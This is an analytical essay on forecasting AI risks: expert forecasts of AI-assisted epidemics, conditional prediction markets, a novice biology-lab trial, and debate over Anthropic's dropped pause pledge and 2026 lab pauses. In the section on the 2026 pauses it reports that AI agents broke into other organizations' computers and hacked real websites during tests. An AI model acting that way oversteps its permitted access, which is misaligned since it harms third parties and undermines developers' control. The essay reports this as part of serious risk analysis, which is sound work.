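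A report of these forecasts should also show how far the experts disagreed. The study's summary gives a 95 percent confidence interval for each median, which shows how much the median might change with a different sample of experts. That interval can be narrow even when the experts disagree enormously. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes the institute's later survey of 77 forecasters, which gives a better idea of the disagreement. These forecasters estimated the risk of a slightly broader outcome, which also included outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The median was again 0.3 percent, but a quarter of the forecasters said 0.005 percent or less and a quarter said 1 percent or more. Those two figures correspond to one such outbreak in 20,000 years and one in a century.

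### A capability that arrived five years early

The median participant in the 2025 study thought that AI would not match the top virologists until after 2030. According to TIME, the survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025, and participants did not know that SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention nonprofit, was already giving AI models the test. In April 2025, SecureBio announced that the models could outperform expert virologists. The Forecasting Research Institute says OpenAI's o3 matched a group of top performers, and thinks that AI had probably reached another of the listed capabilities too.

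TIME combined the forecast with the test result in its headline, "Today's AI Could Make Pandemics 5 Times More Likely, Experts Predict". It treated the conditional estimate of 1.5 percent as the current risk because the condition had been met. This reasoning works only if the test score itself worried the experts.

Part of the increase may have come from other abilities that experts assumed AI would have alongside the test result. An expert who expected the result after 2030, but had to imagine it by early 2026, was imagining AI at least four years ahead of her expectations. She might have believed that the score alone would add 0.2 percentage points to the risk, and that the other dangerous abilities she would expect in such a world would add another full point. Her honest forecast would then be 1.5 percent, but it would be wrong to attribute the whole increase to a model that did well on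 one virology test and lacked those other abilities.

The later survey suggests that forecasters did not think the test result raised the risk fivefold. By then o3 had met the condition, so anyone who accepted the earlier panel's conditional forecast should have said about 1.5 percent, but the median was 0.3 percent. This is only a rough check, because the later group included partly different kinds of experts and some may not have heard about the result. Asking the original panel again would be a better check, and the institute told TIME it planned to do so. If those experts still said 0.3 percent, they would be contradicting their own conditional forecasts.

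### Why these forecasts are hard to score

A conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition occurs. The 0.4 percent forecast will be scored only if AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza and both safeguards are in place. The 1.5 percent forecast will be scored, because AI has passed the test. But a forecast for 2028 that assumes AI had not passed the test can never be scored, so the impact estimate can't be scored either.

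Even the forecasts that resolve will provide very little evidence about which probabilities were accurate, because each year happens only once. If 2028 passes without such an epidemic, the Brier score will be 0.000009 for someone who said 0.3 percent and 0.000225 for someone who said 1.5 percent. The lower score is better, but both forecasters expected a year without an epidemic. If the annual risk stayed constant, it would take about 57 years without an epidemic for the evidence to favor 0.3 percent over 1.5 percent by two to one, and about 250 years to favor it by twenty to one. A single epidemic would favor the higher figure by five to one.

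### Conditional markets

Some economists prefer to learn what people think by letting them bet. In a prediction market, traders buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 40 cents suggests a probability of about 40 percent. A conditional market refunds everyone if a stated condition isn't met. In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed using pairs of these markets to inform decisions. One market would forecast the outcome if the government acts and the other if it doesn't, and officials would choose the option with the better price. Hanson later called government by such markets "futarchy".

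The prices can mislead officials even when every trader is well informed. Suppose a government has a 10 percent chance of receiving a secret warning about a planned attack, and is much more likely to impose emergency AI safeguards if it receives one. The numbers below are invented.

| | Government imposes safeguards | Epidemic risk with safeguards | Epidemic risk without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret warning (10% chance) | 90% of the time | 3% | 5% |
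| No warning (90% chance) | 10% of the time | 0.2% | 0.3% |

Half of the cases with safeguards follow a warning, so the price in that market should be 1.6 cents. The price in the market without safeguards should be about 0.36 cents, because a government that imposes none has probably received no warning. Comparing the prices suggests that safeguards raise the risk by more than 1.2 percentage points, but imposing them in every case would lower it from 0.77 to 0.48 percent. Both prices are correct, but the difference between them is misleading for the same reason that sanctions seemed to cause wars.

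In this example the distortion comes from officials knowing something that traders don't. The blogger Dynomight argued in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025) that the distortion can remain even if officials have no secrets and just follow the prices. For example, a market might flip whichever of two coins has the higher price and refund the bets on the other. Coin A lands heads 60 percent of the time. Coin B has a 59 percent chance of always landing heads and a 41 percent chance of always landing tails, and traders may learn which before the market closes.

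Coin A is slightly better, but a sensible trader will pay much more for coin B. If she pays 90 cents for B and it turns out to always land heads, its price rises, the market flips it and she makes 10 cents. If it turns out to always land tails, its price collapses and she gets her 90 cents back. So B might trade at 90 cents while A trades at 60. B's price is a reasonable forecast of what happens if the market ends up choosing B, but it is 31 points too high as an estimate of what would happen if someone flipped B today.

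*Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* describes what happened when a user of the betting site Manifold set up this market. Traders bid B well above A, as Dynomight had predicted. But once they learned what kind of coin B was, they corrected the prices before the market closed.

Both sides could cite this as support. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that the early prices were badly biased, but replies that the bias appears only when information arrives after traders set the price and before someone makes the decision. He advises announcing the timing of a decision just before making it, and letting people with inside information trade. Officials who don't know when they will decide can hold a new market at each possible moment, with "wait" as one of the options.

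This seems right in principle, which would mean the flaw isn't fundamental. But it would be hard for a government deciding on AI safeguards to do, because its intelligence officers would have to bet on what they know. The government would also have to ignore the prices until the last moment, while a minister preparing a law needs an estimate months ahead. A commenter on Dynomight's post argued instead that the distortion mostly affects options the market is unlikely to choose, so the best option would still usually have the highest price. Dynomight's coins are a counterexample. Even where this defense holds, it helps only with choosing an option, because estimating the impact of that choice also requires an accurate price for the rejected option.

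### Choosing at random, and what it costs

Traders may also lie. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a manager who will hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The markets put developer A at 60 percent and B at 80. An expert agrees about B but thinks A's chance is 70 percent. If she says so, the manager still hires B, the market on A is void and she earns nothing. If she instead pushes B's price below 70, the manager hires A, and she gets paid for correcting A's price, while her lie about B is never tested because B isn't hired.

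The remedy is to give every option some chance of being chosen, whatever the prices, and to scale up the payments for unlikely choices. Suppose the manager hires the developer with the better price 95 percent of the time and the other developer 5 percent of the time. Payments for forecasts about the less likely developer are multiplied by 20 (1 / 0.05). The expert then has a 5 percent chance of getting 20 times the normal payment for her correction to A, which on average equals the normal payment. She no longer gains by changing whom the manager hires, so she has no reason to lie about either developer.

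Chen and colleagues proved that if any option has no chance of being chosen, no payment rule can make honesty the uniquely best policy for every expert. To keep experts honest, the decision-maker must therefore sometimes choose an option that is worse according to their forecasts. A government that believed the panel's figures and randomly went without safeguards 1 percent of the time would expect to add only 0.0085 points to the annual risk on average. But if the lottery selected no safeguards, the government would have to leave the public with an extra 0.85-point risk of an epidemic to keep its forecasters honest, which a minister would probably struggle to defend.

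Making the bad choice rarer doesn't remove the difficulty, because it raises the payments. If the chance is one in a thousand, payments are a thousand times the normal size, and the market sponsor's maximum loss grows without limit as the chance approaches zero. Randomizing also doesn't solve the problem that epidemics are rare, so one year without safeguards would almost certainly pass without an epidemic, whatever the safeguards' true effect.

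A decision-maker can avoid the lottery by asking for a recommendation or a proxy forecast instead of an impact estimate. In *Eliciting predictions and recommendations for decision making* (2014), Chen and colleagues showed that for many kinds of preferences, payments can lead a single expert to recommend the action the decision-maker would prefer. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) suggests asking for forecasts of a related quantity, or proxy, and basing the decision on them. This should work best when the proxy becomes known whatever the decision-maker does. For biological risk, one such proxy is how much AI helps beginners in a laboratory, which researchers can measure in a few months.

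### A trial with laboratory novices

In the summer of 2025, the nonprofit Active Site ran the largest public trial of whether language models help novices do laboratory biology. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report that 153 people with very little laboratory experience spent eight weeks attempting five tasks that together represented the work of making a virus. Of these, 77 people chosen at random could use the leading language models and the internet, while the other 76 could use only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

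The main outcome, fixed in advance, was completing the three core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) completed all three. The ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it is 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62.

Given a success rate of 6.6 percent with the internet alone, that wide interval allows a success rate with AI of anywhere from 1.6 to about 17 percent. The trial found no significant benefit from AI, but Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, because success rates were lower than the 19 and 40 percent or so they had planned for.

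Other results point to some benefit. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks. In cell culture, for example, 69 percent of them succeeded, compared with 55 percent of those without AI. The AI group also got further on 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers designed an analysis that pooled all the tasks. They estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues conclude that the models "did not substantially increase" completion of complex procedures. Nine successes on the main outcome are too few to support so firm a conclusion about it.

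Developers have since replaced all the models used in the trial, which also limits what anyone can conclude from it today. The newest came out in August 2025, when the trial was nearly over. The researchers warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case. Their participants worked alone, could not study between sessions and had eight weeks, while a determined attacker might have years. But the participants received a fully equipped laboratory, which an attacker would have to find.

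Participants in the trial could use OpenAI's o3, which had matched top virologists on the virology test, but it evidently did not bring beginners up to the level of virologists. Both groups said YouTube had helped them more than any single language model. So a condition about test scores was a poor proxy for the practical help that would make an epidemic more likely.

Before seeing the trial's result, the 77 forecasters in the later survey gave median forecasts of 12 percent success for the internet group and 27 percent with AI. Parry and colleagues report that superforecasters came closest to the actual success rates, with 8 and 16 percent, and virologists did worst, with 30 and 40. But the virologists' medians imply that AI raises the success rate by a third, which is nearer to what the trial found than the doubling implied by the superforecasters' medians. People can be badly wrong about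 how hard a task is and still have a reasonable idea of how much a tool helps with it.

After learning the result, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered again lowered their estimate of the 2028 risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. The estimates also converged, but this is weak evidence that they became more accurate, because the forecasters had also seen each other's answers.

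Survey respondents also estimated the risk under hypothetical results from a future trial. Their median estimate was 0.3 percent if 5 percent of people with AI completed the core tasks, 0.7 percent if 25 percent did, and 1.3 percent if 50 percent did. These answers nearly fit a rule in which 0.2 percentage points of risk do not depend on novices, and the other 0.1 points, at a 5 percent success rate, grow in proportion to novices' success. By this rule, the risk would be about 0.46 percent at the top of the actual trial's interval, 2.62 times the success rate. That is well below 1.5 percent, so the fivefold increase looks too high for the models of mid-2025, at least for novices. The rule only summarizes opinions, and the trial did not measure what AI does for people who already have laboratory training.

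### "Cannot rule out"

Companies have to decide on safeguards before trials like this one produce results. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stricter protections against misuse for weapons. It said it had not established that the model crossed its danger threshold, which concerns significant help to people with basic technical training, but could no longer clearly rule this out. Two months later OpenAI took similar precautions with its ChatGPT agent, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 noted that several developers had added safeguards during 2025 because their tests could not rule out such help.

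"We cannot rule it out" means only that the evidence against something is not strong enough. The range of probabilities this leaves open depends on how strong the speaker thinks the evidence should be. A company that considers a danger ruled out once its probability is below 5 percent could use the phrase for a probability of 6 percent or 90 percent. Like Sherman Kent's "possible", the phrase does not specify the odds.

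The phrase can also become true either because the model is more dangerous or because the test is weak. It would be true even for a company that had tested nothing. The novice trial could not rule out that AI doubles beginners' success. With ten times as many participants and the same success rates, the interval would have been roughly 0.5 to 1.2, which would have ruled out a doubling even though the models were no safer.

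The trial's interval excludes a fivefold increase in the success rate but not a doubling, so someone could describe the same result as reassuring or alarming by choosing which effect size to mention. A company's statement that it can't rule out "meaningful help" is therefore unclear unless it specifies the size of the effect.

It can still be reasonable to act on the phrase, because a precaution against an unlikely harm can be worth taking if the harm is large and the precaution is cheap. Suppose that a model that really does help novices would, if released without safeguards, add 0.1 percentage points to the annual chance of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, beyond what rival models add anyway. That is 100 expected deaths a year. Suppose also that safeguards would prevent half of those deaths and cost $20 million a year, and that preventing a death is worth $10 million. If there is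 a 10 percent chance that the model is that helpful, the safeguards prevent five expected deaths a year, worth $50 million, and the company should adopt them. If the chance is 1 percent, the benefit is only $5 million. The benefit exceeds the cost when the chance is above 4 percent.

"Cannot rule out" is compatible with a risk of either 10 percent or 1 percent, so it can't show that these safeguards are worth their cost. It is a better reason to apply them while tests are under way, since a company can relax a safeguard after a reassuring trial but can't undo an epidemic. That argument weakens if the company never runs the trial. It also weakens if the company uses the same words for every new model, because readers then can't tell whether the risk has tripled since the last one.

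A more useful statement, with invented figures, would read, "Without safeguards, we think there is a 15 percent chance that this model at least doubles the share of novices who can complete the core laboratory tasks, compared with the internet alone, and a 2 percent chance that it multiplies that share by five. We have low confidence in these estimates because the largest trial so far tested older models and few participants succeeded. We are adding safeguards because we think their benefits outweigh their drawbacks if the chance of a doubling is above 4 percent." An outsider who thought the chance was 3 percent could then identify the disagreement, and a large enough trial of the same model could show whether it does double the share.

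## What would happen if one AI developer paused

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety framework, in September 2023. It used to describe the policy as a public pledge not to build or release models that could do catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptable. Many people took this to mean that the company would stop building more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with one that makes no such promise. It justified the change mainly with a claim about what would happen if it alone stopped.

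In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic wrote that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others went ahead without strong ones, this "could result in a world that is less safe". Its reasons were that "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and that responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic has since revised the policy four times, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, keeps the passage and adds only the word "with".

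The sentence claims less than it seems to, because the recklessness of the other developers is part of the "if". Anthropic hasn't said how likely they are to carry on without strong protections. It says only that this situation "has not yet arisen" but "looks likely enough that we want to prepare for it", and people often prepare for things they think have a 10 percent chance of happening. The alternative action, a pause, is also vague. It could mean a month without training or three years without releasing anything, and rivals would be unlikely to respond to both in the same way.

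Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons when it announced the change. Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the American government had become more interested in competitiveness than safety, and one company might be unable to build the safeguards for later models. As an example of such a safeguard, it cited a report by the research organization RAND that calls security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible". But a company that can't build the safeguards can still keep its promise by not building the model, so Anthropic needs the claim about a lone pause to explain why it should build the model anyway.

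The old promise also had an exception. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organization GovAI, describes how it widened. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a bad actor racing towards catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, also allowed this if any rival was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. So Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards that it could weaken if rivals didn't match them, but it now starts from weaker ones and promises more only if rivals do the same or it has a clear lead.

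### From a pause to a less safe world

A lone pause would make the world less safe in the way Anthropic describes only if four things are true: other developers continue at about the same pace, their protections are weaker, the developer that pauses loses influence over how AI develops, and that loss matters more than the risk its own models would have added. The table gives invented probabilities for three readers, with each probability conditional on the rows above it being true.

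| | Supporter | Undecided reader | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others carry on at about the same pace | 95% | 85% | 70% |
| Their protections are weaker | 90% | 75% | 60% |
| The pausing developer loses influence | 85% | 70% | 40% |
| The loss outweighs the risk it would have added | 80% | 60% | 30% |
| All four | 58% | 27% | 5% |

The undecided reader thinks each step is more likely than not, but gives the whole chain only a 27 percent chance. All three readers can agree that a pause "could" make the world less safe. A pause might also backfire in some way the table leaves out, so the chance that it does harm could be higher than the product of the steps' probabilities.

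A pause with a 27 percent chance of doing harm could still raise the risk on average, because the harm might be much larger than the benefit. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that the chance of an AI catastrophe within ten years is 10 percent if a developer carries on, and that 1 point of this comes from its own models, beyond what rivals would cause anyway. Suppose also that losing its influence would add 3 points, because its safety research and its lobbying for regulation would have less effect. If there is a 50 percent chance that the developer loses its influence by pausing, a pause removes 1 point and adds 1.5 on average, so the risk rises to 10.5 percent. If the chance is 25 percent, the risk falls to 9.75 percent. A pause raises the risk if the chance of losing influence is above one in three and lowers it if the chance is below that, and nobody can estimate such a chance precisely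 enough to be sure which is the case.

There is some evidence on the individual steps. Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its own, and that some companies now use similar filters against bioweapons. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Anthropic disclosed a gap in its own protections in its August report: conversations with roughly 50,000 people working for outside contractors had run without the biological filters for almost a year. This doesn't show that rivals' protections are better, but it makes a 90 percent probability that they are weaker seem rather high.

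Outsiders also have trouble estimating the risk that Anthropic's own models add. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's first Risk Report, from February 2026, and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a survey about how people used the model, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. If Anthropic's risk estimate is too low, the case for not pausing will look stronger than it is.

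### Karnofsky's reasons

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new policy at Anthropic, gave a much fuller argument in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He thinks at least some companies not far behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. He expects that, in the current political climate, a company that paused and raised the alarm would look "deluded and over-alarmist" and would probably make it easier for its competitors to raise money and hire.

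This prediction depends on what he calls the "grey zone", a period when a developer can no longer show that its model is safe but cannot yet convince anyone else that it is dangerous. This period can last a long time. Nine months after Anthropic added its stricter biological protections, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. If the old policy had forced a pause as soon as safety was in doubt, the company would have had little evidence to show a skeptical government. The inconclusive trial with laboratory novices is a fair example of his point.

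Karnofsky also thinks the leader in a race is the most credible party to propose a draw, so a company that falls behind loses some of its power to persuade others to slow down. He also worried about the promise's effect inside Anthropic. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have been extremely damaging to the company, so he felt enormous pressure to find that it hadn't. He doesn't think anyone made an unreasonable call as a result. But a promise that makes honest risk estimates damaging to the company is a problem even if rivals would respond to a pause as its supporters hope.

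These arguments are mostly against promising to pause rather than against pausing itself. Karnofsky says a lone pause could be a good idea in some plausible future circumstances, but he has very little confidence that he could specify them well enough in advance to bind the company. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate. Someone could therefore accept nearly everything Karnofsky wrote and still think Anthropic should stop training larger models now.

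Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to accept it. They agree that the collective action problem is real, and they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They would rather a company admit that it wouldn't pause than leave in place a promise it won't honor. They still think that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They argue that a real pause would have been a credible signal of danger and "could have galvanized action" by others. Their "could" is no more precise than Anthropic's. In the example above, a 20 percent chance that a pause leads governments to remove 3 points of risk would lower the risk by 0.6 points on average, enough to turn the half-point increase into a slight reduction.

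### Are rivals' plans fixed?

Much of the criticism is about whether Anthropic can treat outside conditions as fixed. One commenter on Karnofsky's post objected that political will is partly the responsibility of the leading developers, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, could help create it by saying publicly that a pause is possible and desirable. On this view, Karnofsky's pessimism applies mainly to a pause without a public campaign. But Karnofsky did consider using a pause to raise the alarm, and expected it to fail. The two disagree about how the public would react, and neither has much evidence.

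Rivals' pace may also depend on Anthropic's. According to Mowshowitz's summary, the August report describes several ways the company speeds up AI development elsewhere. Competitors train their own models on Claude's answers, use Claude in their research, and pick up ideas from Anthropic's. Its success also attracts investment to the whole industry. Mowshowitz adds that companies, OpenAI in particular, push harder when they are behind. If he is right, a pause at Anthropic would slow its rivals somewhat even if none of them chose to slow down. But some of these effects would fade slowly, since competitors could keep using models Anthropic had already released.

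Other critics object to the broken promise. One wrote that Anthropic employees had told him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company even if it later wanted to change course. Mowshowitz also writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people had relied on the promises when making important decisions. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specific examples of who promised what. The complaint can be justified even if pausing alone would be harmful, but it is also relevant to the estimate. Anthropic's influence depends partly on whether people believe its commitments, so continuing development after dropping one also reduces its influence, which the policy's sentence doesn't mention.

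Another commenter was astonished that so few people had pointed out the financial conflict of interest. The commenter wrote that Amodei stood to become a billionaire when Anthropic sold shares to the public, and that Karnofsky would gain through his wife. In the August report, Anthropic concluded that the benefits of continuing to develop AI outweigh the costs. Mowshowitz remarked, "They would think that", though he sees both sides of the argument. A conclusion that serves a company's interests may still be true, but readers should give little weight to the company's confidence and look for the parts of its case that outsiders can check.

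### Using rivals to justify a risk

Anthropic's policy has rules for decisions that rely on this kind of reasoning. It defines a marginal risk analysis as an argument that the risks from Anthropic's own systems are "relatively lower" given "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Those other risks are unavoidable only if nothing Anthropic does will change what its rivals do, which the critics dispute.

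Even when the assumption is true, marginal risk can mislead people about the total. Suppose five companies offer equally capable models without safeguards, and a terrorist needs only one of them. Withdrawing any one model wouldn't reduce the risk, so each company can honestly report a marginal risk of zero, even though together they created all of it. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all indicate in their safety frameworks that they consider risk relative to competitors' models. Anthropic has, however, promised to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if it thinks its contribution is small.

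Further duties apply if Anthropic decides that the industry's overall risk is high and justifies going ahead partly by its marginal contribution. Its Risk Report must then cover

- how its models and safeguards compare with those of relevant competitors,
- how these comparisons affected its assessment,
- what benefits, if any, come from keeping its models or advancing the frontier, and
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

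The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, normally approve these reports. If marginal risk "plays a major role" in the decision, the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board, must also give explicit approval. The policy doesn't define "major" and leaves judgment calls about how to interpret the policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer. One of the two usual approvers therefore also judges whether the board and the Trust must approve a report.

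Anthropic may never have had to follow these rules. According to Mowshowitz, the August report discusses both absolute and marginal risk but rates the absolute risk from Anthropic's models as low in each area it covers. Given those ratings, the condition that the industry's risk is high would probably not be met.

The required disclosures don't include an estimate of what rivals would do if Anthropic stopped. The board would have more to examine if the report included a statement like this, with invented figures: "If for six months we train no model more capable than our current best, we think there is a 90 percent chance that a rival will overtake us, and a 50 percent chance that one will do so with weaker safeguards than ours. We put the chance of an AI catastrophe within ten years at 10.5 percent if we pause and 10 percent if we don't. We have low confidence even that pausing would raise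 the risk, because no leading developer has paused for six months." A director might reasonably ask why a half-point difference, estimated with so little confidence, should decide whether Anthropic pauses.

### When Anthropic leads, and when OpenAI's rivals cut corners

Anthropic still promises to delay in one situation where a pause would be less likely to let others overtake it. The promise applies if Anthropic has built, or is about to build, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. To meet that standard, the model must be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress must have roughly doubled in speed, plausibly because of automated research. If both conditions hold, Anthropic will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained,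 or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

This promise fits the company's reasoning about pausing alone. But it requires clear evidence of a lead, so doubt about what rivals are doing favors continuing. Karnofsky acknowledges that it is very hard to know how capable competitors' unreleased models are. The promise also ends when the lead ends, whether or not the model has become safer by then. Under a separate commitment, if all competitors at that level can make strong arguments that their risks are contained, Anthropic would delay until its own precautions were at least as good as theirs. If some rivals are careful and others aren't, neither promise requires a delay, though Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" one.

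The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a narrower clause. If a rival releases a model with highly dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm that the rival has done so and judge that lowering them won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

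The clause depends on an event OpenAI can observe, a rival's release of a dangerous model with weak protections. Anthropic based its new policy on a forecast that such a release was likely enough to prepare for. OpenAI's version is easier to check, and the requirement to stay more protective than the rival limits how far OpenAI can lower its own protections. It still includes an impact estimate, since someone has to judge what counts as a "meaningful" increase in risk. If every company stayed only slightly safer than the least careful one, they could all end up with poor safeguards. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules, so the clause may not last.

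### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in 2026, after their AI agents had broken into other organizations' computers during tests. OpenAI described its summer pauses in *Path to Astra* (September 2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). The Press Trust of India and the Associated Press reported a further OpenAI pause in September.

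| Company | What it stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Some training of its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned training run of this kind | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk training environments; it also halted outside cyber evaluations | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Until confident in added safeguards |

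OpenAI's pause did not lead its rivals to stop. In Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), published on 14 August, an analyst thought that Anthropic's failure to commit to a pause "would most likely propel them to reach AGI first" (AGI is artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most mental work). Anthropic was using an unreleased model heavily for its own coding and research, and it released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, just after Reuters reported that OpenAI was shelving its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

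These releases are only weak evidence that rivals don't respond to pauses, because developers work on such models for months and would almost certainly have released them anyway. Suppose that rivals keep to their schedules during a two-week pause 98 percent of the time if they never respond to pauses, and 95 percent of the time if they would respond to a year-long one. An analyst who thought the two possibilities equally likely should, after seeing rivals keep to their schedules, raise the probability that they never respond from 50 percent to only 51 percent.

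The summer pauses are also poor tests of whether a developer loses influence by pausing. OpenAI kept selling its existing models, and it began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after restarting the training run it had paused. Customers had little time or reason to leave. A longer and more complete pause might have reduced OpenAI's influence much more.

It is also hard to tell whether Anthropic paused some training because OpenAI did or because it had found similar problems of its own. The second seems more likely. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic discovered that its models had hacked real websites only when the events at OpenAI prompted it to review its old tests. So OpenAI's accident apparently changed Anthropic's behavior, but this doesn't show that OpenAI's pause did.

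The best evidence that rivals respond to each other comes from a commitment that demands less than a pause. On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow the pace of AI development, and said that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever others did. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with him about pacing and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Three days later Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns. One company's protections can evidently influence another's, at least when matching them takes little sacrifice. It is unknown whether rivals would also match a company that gave up months of training, and China's response to a slowdown across the whole United States is even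 harder to predict.

OpenAI's September pause could be more informative because it covers more of the company's work and has no fixed end. If it lasts for months, outsiders could check whether rivals bring forward training runs or loosen their safeguards, and whether OpenAI's customers and researchers leave for competitors. To tell whether rivals had changed course, outsiders would need to know what those companies planned before the pause, and companies rarely publish such plans.

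## What China would do if the United States slowed AI development

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), they wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. The frontier is the most capable AI at any given time. The signatories didn't call for a stop or a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

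Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the difficulty of going first, in which no lab could risk slowing down alone. A law that slowed every American company at once would remove that difficulty inside the United States, but it wouldn't bind Chinese companies. People who oppose a slowdown often argue that China would then take the lead.

President Trump said "whoever wins AI wins" when he rejected calls to slow down in September, as Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down*. Leavy (2026) criticizes Dario Amodei's plan in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Amodei partly agrees with his critics. According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), he argues that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their companies' lead, because Chinese projects could pull ahead if democracies slowed by more.

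Anthropic had made related claims before. In December 2025, Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee on the company's behalf that advanced chips were the main controllable factor that "could allow" the Chinese Communist Party to close the gap. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published in May, describes how China might catch up by 2028. The plainest version of the claim that China would overtake the United States is in ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, which rejects it. The article describes a common intuition that China would keep roughly its present pace and "eventually" move ahead.

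| Who | What the United States does | For how long | What follows | By when | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump | Slows AI development | Not stated | Someone else "wins AI" | Not stated | Not stated |
| Leavy | Adopts Amodei's plan | Not stated | "A gift to China" | Not stated | Not stated |
| Common intuition | Slows AI development | Not stated | China takes the lead | "Eventually" | Not stated |
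| Amodei | Slows all its companies | By more than their lead | Chinese projects pull ahead | Not stated | "Could" |
| Chhabra | Lets China have advanced chips | Not stated | China closes the gap | Not stated | "Could" |
| Anthropic | Leaves loopholes in its controls | Until 2028 | China draws nearly level, or overtakes | 2028 | Not stated |

None of the six includes a numerical probability. The last two aren't about slowing down, though someone who remembers only that China might catch up could easily cite them against a slowdown. Amodei's is the most useful because it ties the result to the size of the slowdown, so a reader can work out what it implies.

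The outcome, China overtaking the United States, is also vague. Bauschard asks what kind of lead is meant, since one country could have the best model while the other has better robots or more AI in its factories. If an American company released the best model in September and a Chinese company released a better one in October, that would count as overtaking, but it might not change anything either government cares about.

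### Anthropic's two scenarios

In the first of Anthropic's scenarios for 2028, the United States has closed the loopholes in its chip export controls and stopped Chinese labs from copying American models through distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the lead is growing. In the second scenario, the United States has done neither, and Chinese models are "only a few months behind". But in the introduction, Anthropic describes a different outcome for the second scenario, with Chinese companies "even overtaking America".

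Anthropic doesn't give a probability for either. It says a 12-to-24-month lead "may be possible" if policymakers act. It comes closest to an estimate when it describes a "high likelihood" that people will look back on 2026 as America's breakaway opportunity, but nobody could score that prediction.

The wording also treats the two policies differently. The good scenario "can be achieved" if policymakers act, whereas the bad one "happens" if they don't. Suppose the good scenario means a lead of 18 months and the bad one a lead of three. A reader who pairs each policy with its scenario will conclude that tighter controls add 15 months to the lead. But if tighter controls had a 50 percent chance of producing the 18-month lead, and the present controls a 10 percent chance, the expected leads would be 10.5 and 4.5 months, so tighter controls would add only six months.

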